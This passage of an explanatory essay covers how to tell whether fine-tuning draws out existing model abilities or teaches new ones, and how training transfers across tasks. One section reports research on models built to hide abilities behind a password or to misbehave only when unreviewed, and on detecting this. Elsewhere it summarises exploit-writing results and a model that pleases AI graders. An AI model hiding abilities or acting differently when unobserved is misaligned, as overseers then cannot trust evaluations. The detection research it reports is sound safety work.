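Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ for a model trained only on the earlier examples. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss on new answers for the final model, which may have gone through the training data several more times.

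Suppose training on 100 examples reduces the number of bits needed to encode an answer from 4 to 0.4. In one model the number drops right after the first example, and in another it falls steadily over all 100.

| | Falls after the first example | Falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the 100 training answers | 43.6 bits | 220 bits |
| Cost of 100 new answers under the final model | 40 bits | 40 bits |
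| EDL | 3.6 bits | 180 bits |

The two models have equal losses before training and equal losses afterwards, but the second gained 50 times as much information about the task from training. The first seems to have needed only a little information to make the same improvement.

An EDL of 3.6 bits would be hard to distinguish from zero. The code length of a single answer varies, and if it typically differs from the average by about 1 bit, the total for 100 answers will typically be off by about 10 bits. A researcher would have to repeat the measurement on many samples of data to establish such a small value, whereas 180 bits would be clear from a single run. EDL can also be negative, either by chance or because training made the model worse at predicting new answers, as happens with overfitting.

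### Four simple cases

If the correct answers to a set of four-option questions are random, there is nothing to learn. A model that gives each option a probability of 25% needs 2 bits to encode each answer throughout training. Encoding 100 training answers therefore takes 200 bits, as does encoding 100 new ones, so EDL is zero. The model may memorise the training answers if it goes through them often enough, but each still took 2 bits the first time, and memorising them doesn't help with new questions. Researchers can create this case by shuffling the answers in real data and use it to check their measurements.

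A single example can sometimes be enough to identify a task. Suppose a model can add, multiply and carry out six other operations on two numbers, but the prompt "17, 24" doesn't indicate which one to use. If the model assigns all eight equal probability and they give eight different results, the first answer, 408, provides 3 bits of information. The model then multiplies every time, and further answers provide almost no new information. The 3 bits identify multiplication but don't contain a method for multiplying, which the model must already have had.

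Donoway and colleagues add that even a yes-or-no answer can supply more than one bit, which is true when the answer is surprising. Suppose one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the others predict "no". A "yes" then supplies 3 bits and identifies the rule, but a "no" is seven times as likely and supplies only 0.19 bits. The average, called the answer's entropy, is 0.54 bits. They overstate this when they say that an answer can have low entropy and still carry many bits of information about the rule on average, because entropy is an upper limit on that information.

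Learning many separate things produces a different pattern. Suppose a model has to learn 100 invented words, and its loss on each word is 6 bits until that word has appeared once in training, then zero. After 10 examples, nearly all the words in a test are still unknown, and EDL is only about 0.3 bits per example. It rises to about 1.8 bits per example after 180 examples, when most of the words have appeared in training, and then falls to 0.6 after 1,000, because there is nothing left to learn. The total levels off at 600 bits, 6 for each word. If a model already has the ability, EDL per example should instead fall from the start. Donoway and colleagues treat this difference as one of the main ways to tell elicitation from teaching, their word for capability creation.

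The format of the answers can obscure that sign. Suppose every training answer begins with "The answer is", which adds 20 bits to EDL on the first example and none after that, while the task itself takes hundreds of examples to learn. EDL per example then falls from 20 bits after one example to 2 after ten, and rises again only when the model begins to learn the task. A researcher who stopped at ten examples would mistake the start of new learning for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

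EDL also averages over all the questions in a test. A rule that saves 5 bits but applies to only one question in a hundred adds 0.05 bits per question, so EDL can be small even when a model has improved greatly in a rare and possibly dangerous subject.

### Measurements on real models

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) measured EDL in real language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When training drew out an ability a model already had, a few bits from a single example were in many cases enough to reach a large fraction of its best performance. Reaching comparable performance by learning something new took orders of magnitude more information.

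The most convincing experiment changed what the models had learned beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication first, in operator notation, reduced the information it later needed on a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. EDL per example rises early on when a model learns a task from scratch, but after this earlier training it fell from the start. Because the researchers had taught the earlier skill themselves, they didn't have to guess whether the model had it. Shuffling the answers brought EDL close to zero, as it should.

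They also tested LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones. LoRA began to fall behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. With a million trained parameters, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching. It isn't obvious why the limits should differ, since a parameter that can store a whole bit about a new skill should have room for a bit about an old one. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of these limits as an open question.

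### Training a handful of parameters

Researchers can also limit how much information a model absorbs in training by limiting how many of its parameters can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

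A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. Panigrahi and colleagues chose their 8,500 parameters after fine-tuning, so the choice could itself carry information about the task, which a random choice can't. However, half the gap was the best result for so few parameters, not a typical one.

Reinforcement learning can get by with even fewer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, added to each weight matrix $W$ of a model an update of the form

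$$\Delta W = U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe its strongest patterns, and the matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. The update can therefore strengthen, weaken and mix patterns the model already has, but can do very little else.

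RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. The rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, one for each of four attempts at 7,500 problems in three passes, but 13 parameters of 16 bits each can hold only 208. The methods of school arithmetic can't fit into 208 bits, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed.

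Some of the 15-point gain may not have been an improvement in arithmetic. For their experiments with harder problems, Morris and colleagues used a published GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, which is higher than the baseline used to measure that gain. Differences in the prompt or the marking could account for the discrepancy, and a tiny update could easily correct for them. The harder tests are more informative. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, full training raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of that gain, and training 196 achieved 87% of it. In the 3-billion-parameter model, training 16 parameters achieved less than a third of the gain from full training.

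SFT did much worse under the same restriction, reaching only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because SFT has to fit every token of the example solutions, including irrelevant details of wording, while a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. If so, the number of parameters a training run needs depends on how much irrelevant detail the data contain, as well as on what the model had already learned.

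They also suggest that the knowledge may already be in the model, and that training the few parameters changes only the model's style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that early RLVR mostly strengthens features related to format. But the few-parameter experiments cover only mathematics, and the Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as the Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

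To show that such small updates work because of pretraining, researchers need to test them on networks that weren't pretrained. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) provides a limited test. A small pretrained language model could learn to classify film reviews when the number of values adjusted in training was only 0.43% to 0.62% of the number of parameters they controlled. Small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. The comparison isn't controlled, as the paper acknowledges, because the networks also differed in design, data and the standard for success.

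### Abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody can be sure which abilities an ordinary model had before fine-tuning, so some researchers build models with a hidden ability and test whether elicitation can find it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, hid abilities more thoroughly. Prompting could still recover them on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning could.

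These experiments confirm that a little training can uncover an ability that a model certainly has. They don't include the comparison that EDL requires, between a model hiding an ability and one that lacks it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five models to misbehave in different ways, such as leaving out obvious risks, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. Each model had a control that always behaved well. Ten attempts to draw out the misbehaviour through prompts and planted text failed to distinguish the models from their controls.

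The researchers then fine-tuned both on open examples of the misbehaviour. When they let only 3% to 10% of the parameters change, the models with the hidden behaviour usually picked up the misbehaviour much faster than the controls. With too few trainable parameters, neither kind of model learned it, and with all parameters trainable, both did. Limiting the information that training supplies can therefore reveal a difference that full training hides, but only if the limit is the right size. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method would give false alarms or miss a hidden behaviour.

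Another of their results shows that the method's results depend more on propensity than on ability. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, and training 5% of the parameters was enough to make it do so openly. Training it to answer English questions in modern Greek took at least 25%. Gemma can presumably write Greek already, so the larger share was probably needed because it had no tendency to switch to Greek, rather than because it had to learn the language.

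### Dependence on the training method

A high EDL doesn't prove that an ability was missing either, because EDL depends on the training method as well as the model and the data. The 3.6 and 180 bits in the worked example could come from one model trained at two learning rates. The first rate would be high enough to change the model's answers after one example, and the second so low that the change takes a hundred. Extra passes through the data can also affect EDL. If they lowered the number of bits needed to encode an answer after training from 0.4 to 0.2, EDL would rise from 3.6 to 23.6 bits in the first case and from 180 to 200 in the second.

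Donoway and colleagues consider EDL's dependence on the training method a feature, since some methods extract more from the same data, and they advise holding the method fixed when comparing models or tasks. That is sensible, but identical settings aren't always a fair comparison. In the letter-counting experiments in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, only models that already had a strongly relevant ability learned the new task at the lowest learning rate, though many of the others could learn it at a higher one. A researcher should therefore measure EDL at several learning rates and check whether the difference between models persists.

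### Prior ability or fast learning

The main objection to using EDL to test whether a model already had a skill is that a fast learner may pick up a new one from very few bits. Such efficient learning is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. Take the invented operation $a \oplus b = 3a - b$, and suppose that a model gives 1,024 formulas equal probability before its first example. Singling out the right one takes 10 bits. In general, if an ideal learner starts by giving the right rule probability $p$ and the examples eventually rule out all the others, its EDL is $\log_2(1/p)$. A low EDL then means only that $p$ wasn't tiny. The model may never have used the rule before, or been able to use it when asked.

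The multiplication experiment doesn't answer this objection. It shows that a model that already has a relevant skill needs less information, but not that every model that needs little information already has the skill.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a study of model size, has the same difficulty. It reports that fine-tuning on only 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 greatly improved the reasoning of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. Training a tiny set of added parameters also worked in the large model, so its advantage was not simply more room to store what it learned. The study suggests that reasoning may already have been partly latent in the large model. But large models may also be better at learning from examples, which would explain the result equally well. The 29 examples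 also may not be a small amount of information, because reasoning models write long solutions and a single one can contain thousands of bits. The small models did get better at predicting new solutions of this kind, even though their reasoning scores hardly changed. EDL measures improvement in prediction, so it could be well above zero for a model that had gained no useful skill.

The objection is much weaker for skills that involve a lot of arbitrary information. Picking one medical identifier out of 18,961 takes about 14 bits, so picking 800 takes about 11,400. A model that could recall all 800 after absorbing 100 bits must have stored nearly all of them beforehand, because even a perfect learner can't deduce an arbitrary code. At the other extreme, 10 bits are enough to specify an operation like $3a - b$ completely. Solving word problems lies in between. It requires English vocabulary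 and facts about the world, which no model could get from 26 bytes, but the last missing step might be a short rule that was new to the model.

A researcher could estimate how fast a model learns by teaching it a made-up skill about as complex as the one in question. If the made-up skill took 5,000 bits and the original took 50, fast learning would be a poor explanation for why the original took so few. Matching their complexity is hard, because a made-up skill that seems equally complex to a person may have much less in common with the model's pretraining data than the original skill does.

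Whether 50 bits uncover a dangerous skill or teach it makes little difference to whether criminals could misuse a model, as long as they can get the right 50 bits. The distinction matters more for forecasting, because elicitation can't take a model beyond what it has already learned, whereas a model that picks up new skills from 50 bits could acquire many that nobody has thought to test for.

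## Whether training on one task improves others

If practice at one task makes a model more capable in general, its scores should also rise on tasks it has never practised, while a narrow skill should leave those scores unchanged. Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. It can be positive or negative, and it comes in degrees. A model that trains on the pencil question and gets better at questions about eggs has generalized very little. Getting better at logic puzzles would show broader generalization, and getting better at Welsh would show even more.

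### What a transfer experiment needs

Comparing finished models from different companies reveals little about transfer because the models differ in too many ways, so a good experiment starts with identical copies of one model. A hypothetical experimenter could train one copy on word problems and reward correct answers, then train another on the same problems for the same number of steps but reward it for putting any answer in the answer box, right or wrong.

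| Copy | Word problems | Logic puzzles | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Rewarded for using the box | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 90 | 46 | 49 |

Of the 16 points gained on logic puzzles, 11 came from learning where to put the answer and only five from learning to get word problems right. Without the middle copy, all 16 would seem to come from practice at word problems. The string-function experiment had a similar control, practice on single functions, which helped with Countdown less than practice on pairs of functions did.

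The experimenter should also choose the tests on other tasks before training and search the training data for anything like them. Repeating the whole experiment several times would show how much the results vary by chance, which matters because transfer effects are often only a few points.

### The same task under new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested a modest kind of transfer by changing a task's rules after training. In a card game, the model had to make the number 24 from four cards, using each once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed instructions through a city, giving its turns as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

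The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which can process images as well as text. Reinforcement learning started from a version that had already had some SFT. The table gives success rates under the new rules, measured per step for navigation.

| Task | Starting score | After SFT on the old rule | After reinforcement learning on the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
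| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

A score of 1.3% is much worse than picking a turn at random would get. The model probably kept answering "north" when the prompt asked for "left", so SFT seems to have damaged its ability to follow a rule it could follow before.

The title claims more than the experiment shows. Reinforcement learning improved the card scores by only three or four points. It also let the model revise its answer after reading a checker's comments, which copying examples doesn't, and allowing more revisions improved the results under new rules. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed the earlier SFT to make the model's output format stable. The experiment shows that a lot of SFT on one rule can make a skill brittle, but not that SFT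 always does. It also provides little evidence about general capability, since it tested the model on the same card game with different values for the kings.

The difference may also come more from the training examples than from the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) takes this view of models that handle images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also cites earlier work in which small models trained on a stronger model's solutions reasoned better than models trained with reinforcement learning.

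### From mathematics to other subjects

A harder test is whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not improved much elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but the models came from many developers and differed in many other ways.

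The researchers therefore trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, the copy wrote its own solutions and got a reward for each correct answer.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
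| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up information) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

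The large gain on planning is the least convincing evidence of transfer in the table. A third copy, fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, gained less than five points in mathematics but still rose to 69.3 on planning. The base model was therefore probably failing the planning test for some simple reason, such as the answer format. The average on the other three reasoning tests rose from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 with SFT.

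Planning also distorts the researchers' summary measure, the Transferability Index. This divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100.$$

The planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, so that one test dominates the average. The copy trained with reinforcement learning has an index of about 80 on other reasoning tasks, which falls to about 15 when planning is excluded. The copy that gained least in mathematics has the highest index, 742, because the index is divided by that small gain.

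That leaves gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming from training only on mathematics problems. This is evidence that reinforcement learning affects more than the practised task, but the training could have drawn out abilities the model already had. If the model learned mainly to write out its reasoning before answering, that habit would help with science and programming without any new ability in either. Giving the base model solved science problems in its prompt would be a useful control.

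We also can't tell whether the reward caused the difference between the two methods. The SFT copy learned from another model's text, while the reinforcement learning copy learned from its own, and training on text in an unfamiliar style changes a model more. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities less than SFT did. Their measure of changes in internal activity is less helpful, because it averages 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for SFT on the tests that need little reasoning, even though the average scores on those tests are 53.2 and 21.1. Fine-tuning a copy on its own correct solutions would separate the effect of the method from that of the text.

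### Unexpected side effects

How much training on one task helps with another often has little to do with how similar the tasks seem. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small base model, on one dataset each and tested every copy on all the tasks. They trained each copy on 10,000 examples using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. The table shows some of the results.

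| Training data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming | Reviews on Flipkart, a shopping site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 21.6 | 63.6 |
| School mathematics | 45.0 | 20.5 | 46.1 |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 13.4 | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Programming | 19.2 | 29.4 | 70.9 |
| Flipkart reviews | 14.6 | 21.8 | 92.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 13.0 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| Film reviews | 12.8 | 22.2 | 85.6 |

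Training on programming improved performance in mathematics, but not the reverse. Training on sorting shopping reviews into positive and negative helped with school mathematics about as much as training on arithmetic did. Training on film reviews made the model better at classifying Flipkart reviews, while training on Amazon reviews made it worse at it.

Krishna and colleagues trace much of this to statistical habits that a model picks up from its training data. One concerns answer length. The arithmetic dataset has very short answers, while programming answers are closer in length to a worked solution in GSM8K. Another concerns how often each label is correct. When the researchers raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart data from about 20% to 50%, the trained model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. The training task and the site the reviews came from were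 the same both times, so the 19-point drop is hard to describe as a difference in general capability.

A base model that starts at 10% has a lot of room for such effects, and larger models that have already been post-trained probably have less. But the study is a good reason to distrust any single instance of surprising transfer, including encouraging ones.

### Forgetting

Negative transfer is often called forgetting. In the experiment with Qwen3-14B, SFT on mathematics cut the score for following precise instructions from 69.2 to 42.3. Every task uses the same parameters, and the SFT loss has no term for tasks missing from the examples, so nothing stops an update from making the model worse at them.

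A model can score lower on a task and still have the ability, as in the letter-counting experiments, where deleting a few neurons brought back an old skill. Spotting made-up information is normally a yes-or-no judgement, so random guessing would score about 50%. The fine-tuned copy's 2.3% therefore suggests that it rarely gave an answer the marking program accepted. It may still be able to recognize a false statement but have forgotten how to reply briefly. One way to check would be to retrain it briefly on the old task, as in the letter-counting experiments.

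Forgetting can also hide positive transfer, so a model's score on an outside test may stay flat or fall even when training improved some of the skills the test requires. If training on mathematics improved a model's reasoning enough to add five points on a law exam, but also made it ignore instructions often enough to lose eight, its score would fall by three.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material into new training, as OpenAI did with pretraining text during RLHF. Timing also matters. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) compares three schedules for adding images to training, all with the same total amounts of text and images. Mixing in a small proportion of images from the start gave scores of 45.5 on text knowledge and 24.8 on programming. Adding them in a high proportion near the end gave 43.1 and 24.0, and worse scores on images too. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on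 text alone, so it shows how to limit harm to text skills but not whether images improve them.

### Hundreds of domains at once

The controlled studies use models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and train on one subject per run. Developers of large models now train on many subjects at once. The Chinese company Moonshot reports on its Kimi blog that it made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains together, and that the model improved in every domain. K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so this at least suggests that a very large model can train in many domains without training in one harming performance in another. The gains aren't evidence of transfer, because the model was trained in all of those domains.

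Another comparison by Moonshot bears more directly on transfer. Its model got steadily better at hacking as post-training continued. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both before releasing the model for anyone to download, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

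Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. K3 solved 33.3%, and a rival model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

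All four scores are multiples of 1/21, to the decimal place given. If the test had 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro solved 19 and 17, and K3 solved 7. Removing the hacking material would then have lowered the result by two tasks, which could easily be chance, but the remaining gain of ten tasks over K3 is much too large to be.

So most of the improvement did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed. The hacking ability probably came partly from general programming practice, since writing an exploit involves reading unfamiliar code, running it, working out why it crashed and trying again, all of which programming tasks teach.

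But the 81% has other possible explanations. The filter can't have caught everything, because ordinary software projects are full of bug reports and fixes that describe security flaws. The removal also affected only the training after K3's pretraining, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking, which was a fair amount. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that in a joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Better programming skills and more persistence may have enabled K3.1 Pro to use that knowledge.

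The remaining score therefore shows that a model can become very good at writing exploits without much deliberate practice at it. It doesn't show that a model with no knowledge of security would have become as good through programming alone. Moonshot could learn more by training one version on the security tasks without the extra programming practice, and another on neither. If the version trained on neither also scored well above 33%, even the programming would matter less than it seems. Whatever the explanation, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to make a model safe by removing one subject from its later training.

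### Research skills that come apart

If skills transferred freely, a model should be about equally good at related kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when its agents did AI research between August and mid-October, they succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

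These figures come from ordinary work, in which researchers chose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed over the period. The gap between 79% and 25% may also reflect harder tasks as much as weaker skill, but it is still wide for two jobs in one company's software.

Judging research ideas has proved even harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, chance typically moves a score by about five points, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than the researchers and only just distinguishable from random guessing.

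Models do far better on questions that an experiment can settle. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments to raise a score on eight research problems, and a separate, fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert, who used 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). By that measure, the best models' skill had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

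Other fields show a similar, if untidy, split. Research taste evidently consists of several skills, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the others. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 proposals written by models with the papers that researchers went on to publish, and found that the models anticipated the broad directions well but the concrete approaches badly.

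### Data, rewards or limits of general capability

One explanation for this unevenness is that models are good at whatever their training data covers. This fits the weak hacking scores of Kimi K3, otherwise a strong model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If K3 learned largely from other models' answers, its training data presumably contained few working exploits. Data could also explain OpenAI's 25%, since the software a company uses to run its models is mostly private and changes constantly. However, a strict version of this explanation doesn't fit K3's successor, which improved enormously at hacking even after Moonshot removed the obvious hacking data.

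Another explanation is that models improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the result. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that AI companies automate these tasks first, leaving people to decide which numbers are worth improving. This best explains why models beat experts on TasteVal but do poorly on TASTE, where the only standard is other people's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the same pattern in practice. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at pleasing an AI grader, but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

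Yet checkable rewards don't explain OpenAI's figures. The agents usually fail at writing code for running models, even though it's easy to check whether the code gives the right output quickly enough. They usually succeed at deciding whether a training run is going wrong, which takes more judgement.

The remaining possibility is that general capability itself is limited, and that models do badly wherever they can't rely on practice. If one general ability carried over to everything, as in the deep explanation of correlated scores, models that design better studies than a leading political scientist should also choose better questions. Hall and Myers found that they mostly don't. But the gains in science and programming after training on mathematics are hard to explain if skills are entirely separate. Transfer appears to be real but partial, and strongest between tasks that use the same methods,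 such as writing out reasoning or testing code.

Low scores on TASTE do not prove a limit either. The test measures agreement with a small group of researchers, and a model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right. A more direct experiment would be to train a model on several thousand expert judgements of proposals in biology and economics, then test it on AI safety. If its agreement rose close to 77%, the earlier low scores were due to a lack of suitable training, and judging proposals is a skill that transfers between fields. If it improved in biology and economics but not in AI safety, each field would seem to need its own training.
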